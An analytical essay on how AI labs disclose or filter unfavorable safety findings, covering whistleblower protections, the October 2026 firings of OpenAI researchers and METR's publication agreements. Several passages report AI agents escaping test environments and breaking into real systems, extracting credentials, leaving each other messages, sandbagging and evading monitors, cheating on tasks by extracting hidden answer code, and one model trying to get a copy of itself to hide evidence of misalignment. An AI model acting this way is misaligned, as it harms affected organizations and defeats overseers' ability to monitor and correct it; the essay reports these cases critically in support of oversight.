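Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July 2026 is the most impressive recent example. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had announced that its models had escaped a test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic's prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. On 27 July, the company tried to notify the three affected organizations but reached only two,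 neither of which had noticed anything.

Outsiders might have uncovered part of this, because PyPI, the public registry for Python software, had automatically removed Claude's malicious package, and a security company's scanner had run it and leaked credentials. But the package had been online for only about an hour, and apparently nobody had connected it to Anthropic. Exposure became more likely once Anthropic had told the victims and Irregular, the outside firm that helped run the test environment. By then Anthropic had already chosen to search its records and act on what it found.

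The disclosure also had some advantages for Anthropic. It came after OpenAI's incident had shocked the public, and Anthropic ended its account by listing how its own incidents differed. It argued that they were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. The wording of the prompt supported that argument, so publishing it was partly a defense as well as an admission. But a company intent on a flattering story could have left out that Opus 4.7 extracted credentials, reached several hundred rows of a real company's data, and carried on after recognizing that the target was real.

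OpenAI had much less choice about disclosing the Hugging Face break-in itself. Hugging Face went public on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. Hugging Face had evidence from its own systems, including lines of code, which it published on 29 July. Outsiders might have had trouble tracing the attackers without OpenAI's help, but OpenAI could not count on that.

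OpenAI's technical report of 26 August is more valuable as contrary evidence because it describes failures that Hugging Face could not have seen. OpenAI disclosed that one of its teams noticed agents leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the kind of test that later went wrong, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

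METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The missed warnings of May and June fell outside that period. A leak or a lawsuit might eventually have revealed them, but the public learned of them in August because OpenAI chose to publish them.

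Forlini points out that OpenAI's report also omits the prompt the company used, and OpenAI did not answer her question about it. The benchmark's creators supply standard prompts that companies can use unchanged or adapt. An unchanged prompt would hardly be a secret, but an altered one might be confidential, embarrassing or both. Forlini also complains that the report leaves out the striking messages between agents that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference. That complaint has less force, since *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a companion post OpenAI published the same day, includes several such messages.

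The third example is from September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra and said that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. According to the *Safety overview*, Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage the testers had requested. OpenAI added that Astra was less likely overall to violate safety restrictions.

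Ordinary customers could not easily have found this out, because they do not see the model's raw reasoning and cannot run OpenAI's internal monitors. Invited testers might have found some of it, under conditions OpenAI set. OpenAI can hardly have run such tests in the two days after the leak about looping, so it probably already had the unfavorable results and would have had to decide what to do with them even without the leak. But the leak had made people suspicious, which may have made leaving the results out riskier.

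All three publications came within five weeks, while reporters were watching both companies closely. They show that labs sometimes report serious failures that outsiders would have struggled to find. They are weak evidence of how a lab handles minor embarrassments when reporters are paying less attention.

David Robinson's public criticisms of OpenAI provide a little further evidence. He led the writing of the company's launch safety reports and resigned in October 2026, accusing it of moving too fast and taking too little care. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* describes his criticisms at some length but does not mention him saying that OpenAI softened the reports. He was well placed to notice any softening and angry enough to resign, though he may have kept some complaints to himself.

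### Filtering without a refusal

A lab can avoid an unfavorable finding by never asking anyone to look for it. Anthropic's incidents were in its records for up to three months before OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search. There is no sign that Anthropic avoided looking, and monitoring so many runs is hard. But a company that did want to avoid bad news could behave the same way and blame a lack of time.

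A lab can also shape the outside research it pays for by choosing which questions to fund. In 2026 OpenAI invited economists to apply for support through its Economic Research Exchange, a program for outside studies of AI's economic effects. It planned to judge proposals on criteria including rigor, feasibility and fit with the program's priorities. Most funders do the same, and independent economists may well reach conclusions that OpenAI dislikes, but they first need OpenAI to consider their question worth funding.

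Framing is easier to see because the text is public. In the title of its first notice about the Hugging Face attack, published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the two companies "partner to address security incident during model evaluation". A reader who saw only the title would not guess that one company's models had broken into the other's systems.

The *Safety overview* for Astra has seven points, and the decline in monitorability is the fifth. Five of the others are mostly good news, and the remaining one describes Astra's dangerous cyber abilities and the protections against them. OpenAI wrote in the overview that monitorability "has decreased". In the longer system card it called this a "substantial decrease", according to Gizmodo. Both statements are true, and the overview links to the card. But many more people read a summary than a system card, and they got the milder wording.

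OpenAI was also vague about monitoring at first. On the day The Information published its story, OpenAI wrote that it would deploy Astra with additional monitoring of its reasoning. Gizmodo contrasts that with the system card, which showed that such monitoring had become less effective. A two-day wait for the release documents is harmless, but a wait of several months would not be. Brundage expected to share his findings at a quite different speed outside industry, which suggests that he wanted to escape slow publication, among other things.

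The hardest papers to see are the ones researchers never submit because they expect a refusal. A researcher who has watched a colleague argue with reviewers for months may pick another subject, perhaps without thinking of this as censorship.

### What evidence could detect it

Researchers' self-censorship can make a biased review process look fair in the most obvious evidence, which is the lab's own record of approvals and refusals, sorted by whether each result was flattering.

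Suppose a lab's researchers finish 100 studies, 60 flattering to the lab and 40 not. Its reviewers would approve 90% of the flattering papers and 60% of the others. If the researchers submit everything, the reviewers approve 54 of the 60 flattering papers and 24 of the 40 unflattering ones, and the bias is plain from the approval rates. Now suppose the researchers correctly foresee 12 of the 16 refusals of unflattering papers and don't submit those 12. The reviewers then approve 24 of 28 unflattering papers, or 86%, against 90% of the flattering ones. The gap has almost disappeared, even though the reviewers' standards haven't changed and the public sees the same 78 papers.

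The remedy is to count studies when they start. Medical researchers register clinical trials before they know the results, partly so that others can notice if a disappointing trial is never published. A lab could register its safety studies with an outside auditor, who could then report how many studies began, how many were published, and how the results of the published and unpublished studies differed, without revealing anything about a model's design.

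Drafts are the best evidence of softened wording. Reuters could show how Google's recommender paper changed because it had seen an earlier version. Reviewers' comments would help show why wording changed, especially if a reviewer asked for caution about bad results but accepted equally bold claims about good ones.

Outsiders can detect some reputational filtering at companies that publish regularly. If a lab has reported the same measurement for every model and then omits it, the omission is suspicious, and readers can ask about it. Outsiders can also repeat a lab's tests on a released model and compare their results with those the lab chose to report. Neither method works for a model that the company never releases or a test that it never mentions.

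Studies that were never started leave no drafts or register entries, so researchers would have to report them. An anonymous survey could ask safety staff whether they had dropped a project or weakened a claim in the past year because they expected objections, and whether those objections concerned confidential information or the lab's reputation. Some respondents would misjudge their managers' likely objections, and unhappy staff might be more likely to answer. But a survey of everyone on a team would be more representative than the accounts of those who resign, which make up much of the evidence so far.

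## What happens to lab staff who speak without approval

A lab researcher whose paper is stuck in review can publish it anyway or show it to someone outside the company. Either step probably breaks the confidentiality agreement the researcher signed on joining, and the most likely penalty is dismissal. American employers can generally fire people without proving misconduct. The First Amendment does not protect the researcher, because it restricts the government, not private employers.

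Dismissal is also expensive, since AI companies pay their staff partly in equity (shares or similar stakes). A fired employee normally keeps the equity they have already earned, called vested equity, and loses the rest. Even vested equity in a private company is hard to sell unless the company allows it, so a former employer may have power over a researcher's savings for years.

A lab can also sue for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of taking secrets before he moved to OpenAI. Suing over an embarrassing safety finding would be riskier, because the lawsuit would draw attention to the finding and might force the company to hand over internal records. A safety researcher is therefore probably more likely to be fired than sued.

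Exclusion from the field is harder to document. Only a few companies build frontier models, and all of them have secrets, so even without an agreed blacklist they may hesitate to hire someone a competitor has accused of leaking. But safety researchers can also work at nonprofits, universities and government institutes, which may be less worried by a lab's accusation.

The duty of confidentiality continues after an employee leaves, and a non-disparagement agreement can forbid criticism as well.

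### OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Vox reported that month that the agreement also forbade signers to reveal that it existed. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee who kept quiet had no complaints or was bound by the agreement.

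Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign, with nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). He had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (Transformer, *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*). He wanted to stay free to criticize the company.

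OpenAI reversed its policy within days of the Vox report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity, dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people who had already signed, except where the promise was mutual. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, it had already worked on anyone who signed to avoid losing their equity.

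Sayidali and her co-authors attribute the reversal to media coverage and say the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. The company did not release former staff from their ordinary duty of confidentiality. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

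Anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. In July 2024 five senators asked Altman about employee agreements that might have discouraged staff from reporting risks to regulators, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. He said that Anthropic was removing the clauses and would not enforce old ones against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. Anthropic's clauses were less coercive than OpenAI's, which put at risk something staff had already earned rather than extra pay for leaving.

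Google took until October 2026 to promise not to enforce the lifelong ban on criticism in some of DeepMind's British contracts. The promise is weaker than deleting the clause, because a nervous former employee still has a signed contract that forbids criticism.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak led the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring before they joined the company. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to a letter the three later published, Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety research can catch up.

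The dismissals followed a search for the source of a leak. After The Information reported on Astra's design on 1 September, OpenAI's security staff called in the three researchers and others and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker. METR had hired Greenblatt on contract to help read the logs of the attack. According to a Wall Street Journal account reprinted in Hindustan Times, security staff found disappearing messages switched on in some of the researchers' Signal chats with him. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

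OpenAI explained the firings in general terms. On 1 October it said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in AFP's *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. It later told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In its 9 October statement, OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it had found a serious breach of trust beyond what they had described in their letter.

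The researchers say they received no written explanation of what they had mishandled. The table lists the reasons they say they heard, with their responses.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets, and he had permission to discuss his proposal on model design with Greenblatt |
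| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way, and with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

Wang's case is the most puzzling. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it must have objected to something else, which it has not publicly identified. TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken and got no direct answer, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*.

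All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. In its statement of 9 October, OpenAI did not accuse them of being the article's source. OpenAI fired them after a leak investigation, and some of them had used disappearing messages. Nobody has publicly established that they leaked a secret or that OpenAI fired them for their views.

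OpenAI's explanation could be true even if every conversation had an authorized purpose. A company can let employees discuss policy ideas with outsiders but require them to do so where it can later check for leaks. The spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved Signal for such conversations, though its use was not the only reason for the firings. Korbak answered that disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Both may be right, but if the messages are gone, neither side can use them to show whether there was a leak.

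Korbak believes that OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. He had also argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property. He had therefore disagreed with management about the same outside contacts that OpenAI cited when it fired him, so the stated reason could plausibly be a pretext.

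OpenAI had tolerated a lot of open criticism. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. The fired researchers also say that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a July petition for an industry-wide slowdown. Criticism alone therefore seems an unlikely reason to single out these three. Their close contact with outside safety groups is a better explanation, and it fits what Balesni and Korbak say they heard.

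Balesni has suggested a more innocent possibility. Part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A company that had just suffered a damaging leak could easily mistake ordinary secrecy for a sign of guilt.

Earlier dismissals have made many people doubt OpenAI's account. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong, that this made the company look worse, and that this may explain why it is vague now. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior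 safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. These cases justify suspicion, but each is disputed, and they cannot show why OpenAI fired anyone in October.

### Fear among colleagues

The three researchers say that the firings have frightened their former colleagues. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns.

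This evidence is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with the company. Current employees have reason not to confirm it, so their silence is weak evidence either way. But the fear does not depend on who is right about the dismissals, because an employee who can't tell what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organizations "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI strongly agreed with the letter's main recommendations, but its statement of 9 October contained no such rules.

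*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman on 29 October to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They also asked what the three fired employees had shared and with whom, why that was a firing offense, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups, and they set a deadline of 13 November. The lawmakers cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack, and that executives had replied that testing had to move fast.

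Korbak and his colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to retreat from outside evaluation. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations, so it did not abandon outside evaluation altogether.

### What whistleblower law covers

The three would have had a stronger legal position if they had told California's attorney general whatever they told Greenblatt. SB 53, a state law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting dangers or to use contracts that prevent such reports. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company who have authority over them or can investigate the problem. The law does not list journals, reporters or outside safety groups as recipients.

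An employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the statute's rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The statute broadly defines this as a risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A model that conceals its misconduct in 5% of coding runs might be evidence of such a risk, but the employee would have to explain how.

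*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to California's AI law narrowed which employees are protected and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The final law covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes someone who tests models for sabotage, but may exclude a product engineer who happens to notice the same behavior.

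SB 53 could still help the fired researchers, because it protects some warnings made inside the company. A researcher would first have to prove in court that their warnings about monitoring met the law's high threshold for protection, which is far from certain, and that they contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway for legitimate reasons. To do that, it would need a much more specific explanation than it has given in public.

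European Union law gives more protection to people who go public. Since 2 August 2026, its 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The directive protects employees, former employees and contractors who report a breach internally or to an authority. It can also protect people who publish after an authority has failed to act in time, or when they reasonably believe the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public. Anyone who meets the directive's conditions may reveal a trade secret if that is necessary to expose the breach.

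However, the directive protects reports of broken laws, and an alarming experiment may not show that anyone broke one. The directive also does not cover Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters. A 1998 British law protects workers who report dangers to health or safety through the proper channels, and it voids contract terms that would prevent them from doing so. DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism could not lawfully have stopped such a report, though staff who did not know the law might have thought it could.

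The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, and *A Right to Warn* pointed out that the dangers its signatories feared often came from legal conduct. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would help close that gap. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report that a company failed to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

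The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and a supporter would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and many have promised to investigate technology companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Another pending federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken existing protections. It would set safety rules for the most capable models. The office of one of its sponsors told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that it would also replace state frontier-safety laws, including California's, with federal ones. Whether the staff protections in California's SB 53 survived would depend on the final wording.

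### Why a report has more protection than a paper

Lawmakers protect reports to authorities more strongly than publication because an authority can investigate a danger without telling the company's competitors about it. Since 2016, US trade-secret law has given people immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Someone who publishes the same secret in a paper gets no such immunity, even if they do it to warn people.

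An authority can demand records and interview staff, so it can check a claim before the claim harms anyone's reputation. Readers of a paper usually have to trust the author, who may have misunderstood a test or have a grudge against the employer. These are good reasons to encourage staff to report to an authority before publishing.

But a confidential report does much less for science. Suppose the employee takes the 5% figure to the attorney general, whose office finds no violation and closes the file. Researchers at other companies would not learn that their own models might hide misconduct in the same way, and outside scientists could not propose a better test. The employee might be fully protected from retaliation and still be unable to publish the finding. Publication is most valuable for safety findings that are important but not yet evidence of a crime or an impending catastrophe, and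 American law gives the least protection to employees who disclose such findings.

### Insiders and outside evaluators

An outside evaluator who breaks a publication agreement faces different losses from a lab employee. A METR employee who published a developer's confidential figure might keep their job if METR supported the decision, but the developer could end METR's access to its models. METR would share the legal costs and could continue its work on other companies' models. A lab employee who published the same figure would usually lose their salary, unvested equity and all access to the evidence.

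An evaluator at METR shares the consequences of speaking out with the organization and has more security than a lab employee, but is not necessarily bolder. METR's managers depend on future access, so they may refuse an employee permission to publish.

The October dismissals show how personal risk differs between lab staff and outside researchers. The three people who had talked with Greenblatt lost their jobs. Balesni says OpenAI's investigators suspected Greenblatt of leaking. OpenAI could not fire him because he did not work there, and METR has since hired him.

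Evaluators may also have less legal protection. SB 53 covers a developer's employees but not the staff of a nonprofit that tests its models. The pending federal bill would include independent contractors, but it is unclear whether that would cover unpaid evaluators, as METR was when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

Retaliation against employees can make outside evaluators less effective even if nobody threatens the evaluators. Embedded evaluators rely on employees to explain confusing records and tell them which ones to ask for. After the firings, Wang said she was worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". An evaluator that is free to publish its findings might then never learn about important logs.

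## Nondisclosure agreements and the developer's right of approval

An outside tester usually has to sign a nondisclosure agreement before a developer will let it use an unreleased model. METR has tested several models on these terms and partly defends them. It thinks developers should be able to share technical details with testers in confidence, and considers it very reasonable for developers to check a report for accidental leaks. But an agreement that protects technical details can also cover the tester's own results and opinions.

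The best public guide to these agreements is three contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025. OpenAI calls them illustrative, and they probably come from more than one contract, since two refer to the tester as a "Supplier" and the third refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party". A given tester may have agreed to only some of these terms.

### What the agreement covers

Under the broadest excerpt, confidential information includes anything about OpenAI's business, technology or research that the tester learns through the work, as well as the tester's own results and the terms of the contract. A tester who signed this version could not disclose those terms unless OpenAI agreed. The usual exceptions cover information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that it properly got from someone else.

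The definition covers conclusions as well as facts. Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model hides its mistakes in 8% of trials, and concludes that OpenAI should not release it. The 8% figure comes from the model's output, and the tester created the conclusion by using the model, so OpenAI could treat both as confidential. The tester could still call the company careless, but could not disclose the finding that best supports that criticism.

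Releasing the model may lift part of this restriction. The excerpt on research papers treats a model as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the tester's proposed publication date. That suggests the 8% figure would stop being confidential on release day, although the broader definition has no such exception. The test applies separately to each version and snapshot of a model, so if the 8% came from an early snapshot and OpenAI retrained the model before selling it, the figure would stay confidential. Testers also work with versions that customers never get, such as "helpful-only" models, which answer harmful requests and so show what a model can do without its safeguards.

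A tester may use its results for noncommercial research but needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing, even if the paper contains nothing confidential. OpenAI can therefore block publication. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer and do not limit its reasons for refusing, though the full contracts may. In some contracts OpenAI also appears to own the results and license them back to the tester.

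The third excerpt is milder. Confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which the tester must protect for as long as they remain secret. The agreement exempts results from the public version of a model and anything the tester develops independently, provided the people who develop it have never had access to the confidential material. The second exemption is of little use to a small organization whose few experts all worked on the test. The tester may also disclose what a law or court order requires, after trying to limit the disclosure and letting OpenAI take part in the proceeding. A subpoena could therefore force the tester to disclose a finding it was not free to publish.

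Two years is long compared with the time between model releases. METR reported on three successive OpenAI models between August 2025 and June 2026. If its contract has the two-year clause, the material OpenAI gave it for the first report will stay confidential until the summer of 2027, when few people will still be deciding whether to use that model.

The quickest way for evaluators to avoid the developer's veto is to repeat their tests after the model's release. In July 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators need no approval to publish tests they run independently on the deployed model, but do need it for pre-release results. Repeated tests come too late to warn anyone before release, and evaluators can't repeat tests that required a special version of the model.

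### METR's notes on independence

METR's reports on GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) each include a "note on independence". METR did the work under what it calls a standard NDA. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal teams had to review and approve each post.

METR says in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the reviewers were checking for confidential material and intellectual property, not approving its conclusions about risk. METR says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, and that it can freely publish whatever depended only on access that has since become public. But it also says OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

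Lawyers can judge what a contract protects, and engineers what a competitor could use, but a communications team mainly looks after the company's image, so it is a little odd as a choice for a confidentiality check. The team may have had an innocent role, such as making sure that a post did not name a model before its launch. Still, METR was relying on people whose usual job is close to the kind of filtering that the informal understanding ruled out.

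METR removed three things from the GPT-5 report, according to Lucas Sato, a staff member who listed them in a reply on LessWrong:

- additional details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August

Sato says that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. Cutting the raw reasoning is easy to justify, because OpenAI keeps it from customers and a competitor might learn from long samples. The cut to the checklist matters more, because it removed part of the evidence for a reassuring conclusion. The checklist was a set of questions to OpenAI about the model, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Nothing suggests that the missing wording was unfavorable.

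The exact wording of a developer's assurances can matter. In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR summarized OpenAI's assurances, including that there was "no direct training pressure" on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. The word "direct" leaves open whether some other part of the training might have had that effect. METR had not verified the assurances and assumed for its assessment that they were true.

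### How a secret can support a conclusion

METR disclosed only one thing about one of the assurances in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, that OpenAI "shared confidential information related to our assumptions" about how capable OpenAI's systems might become in the following six months.

METR had estimated that the model could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 42 minutes. It projected that this figure, called a time horizon, would reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 in the worst case. The projection allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally for 60 days before release. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. Confidential information it received later made METR more confident in a final upper limit of 20 hours, a level it considered too low for the catastrophes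 it was studying.

If the information had shown that OpenAI was 180 days ahead, the extra 120 days would have doubled METR's worst case to almost 27 hours, well past the 20-hour limit. This assumes the faster of the two trends METR compares its results with, in which time horizons double every four months. METR could still have published the estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, because anyone could repeat those tests on the released model. But OpenAI could have blocked the higher projection and the conclusion that the risk was greater than METR had thought.

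The table applies METR's account of what it may freely publish to the main things OpenAI gave it for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| What METR received | Can outsiders get it after release? | Could OpenAI block conclusions that depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The final version of the model | Yes | No |
| A "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards | No | Yes |
| The model's raw chain of thought | No | Yes |
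| OpenAI's answers to questions, benchmark scores and reports of internal incidents | Only what OpenAI publishes | Yes, if they depend on the unpublished part |

Once the model is public, OpenAI has little power over METR's ordinary test scores. It has the most power over METR's judgment of what those scores mean, because METR can't judge the risk without knowing how OpenAI trained the model and how the model behaved inside the company.

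### How METR's terms changed after August 2025

METR said in its GPT-5 report that no other report on its site had needed a developer's approval. Within three months, the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report needed approval too, and METR's later notes omit the remark. METR's *Updates* page lists seven more pieces about Anthropic's models, monitoring and risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic had a different kind of influence over at least some of them.

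In September 2026, METR drafted a summary for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 system card under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR signed off on the final text. Being able to edit gave Anthropic more influence over the wording than it would have had if it could only accept or refuse the draft, and readers don't know what it changed. Either side could block the joint text, but Anthropic could still have published its system card without it.

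METR had much more freedom in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) drew on non-public material from Anthropic and published its view that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. It also published an appendix on how the review worked and how two versions of it differed. So a developer can share confidential material with a tester and still accept an unfavorable public judgment that draws on it. But Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic omits some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, because they were confidential.

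OpenAI's terms also differed from project to project. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for allowing more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. The GPT-5.6 Sol post used OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire from the pilot of that reporting exercise, but publishing the post again required OpenAI's approval.

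### What readers can infer from an unused veto

Readers can reasonably take each post as METR's honest opinion. METR volunteered that OpenAI could have blocked some of its conclusions, but says the review did not change them. OpenAI's reviewers approved posts that contained this disclosure, which is a small point in the company's favor.

The veto does more harm to what readers can infer from a series of reports than to what they can infer from a single one. Suppose a tester evaluates ten models, finds eight reassuring and two alarming, and the developer blocks the two alarming reports. Each of the eight published reports is honest, but someone who reads them all will think the tester has never found a model alarming. If the contract is also confidential, the tester may not be free to say that two reports are missing.

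METR's three posts are weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat an alarming report, because none of them reached an alarming conclusion. They are better evidence that OpenAI tolerates the publication of embarrassing details. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run in the same test setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The cheating made the model's time horizon almost impossible to measure. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

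The post also disclosed that, in incidents inside OpenAI, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR had learned this from OpenAI, so OpenAI could probably have stopped METR from being the first to publish it. OpenAI's communications and legal teams allowed the disclosure.

But METR's overall judgment was favorable. It was reassured that these incidents had been detected, taking this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. It also concluded, partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. If METR had instead concluded from the same scores that the model was too dangerous to develop further, OpenAI would have had a motive and the legal right to block publication of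 that conclusion, though nobody knows whether it would have done so.

The informal understanding is some protection, but the two sides describe the review differently. METR mentions only confidentiality and intellectual property. OpenAI says it reviews and approves outside publications for "both confidentiality and factual accuracy", and gives METR's GPT-5 report as an example. Correcting a wrong date or a misdescribed test helps everyone, but the two might sincerely disagree about a statement such as "the company's monitoring would probably miss sabotage". OpenAI might consider it factually inaccurate, and METR might consider it a judgment about risk. The informal understanding would be most useful in that dispute, where the written contract would favor OpenAI.

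If OpenAI refused approval, METR could stop working with it, and people who expect a METR report with each important model would notice that one was missing. These risks probably make OpenAI reluctant to block a whole report. They protect METR less against a request to soften one paragraph just before a launch, when METR has little time to argue. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR got its first access on 4 November 2025. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected its results and that it should ideally rerun the tests, and on 14 November it sent OpenAI a preliminary report for review.

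METR concludes that the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public can rely on. Oversight has to work when the overseer and the company disagree, and in that case the company could get its way on any conclusion that depended on its private information. OpenAI describes outside assessments as an independent layer that protects it against confirming its own beliefs. That can also be true, since METR chose its own tests and may well have caught mistakes that OpenAI would have missed, but the public would not necessarily hear about a serious disagreement.

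Ending the veto would not turn these evaluations into oversight either, because METR would still depend on OpenAI's unverified answers. METR also warns that future models might learn to evade monitoring and so misbehave less visibly. It says an ordinary pre-release test cannot rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

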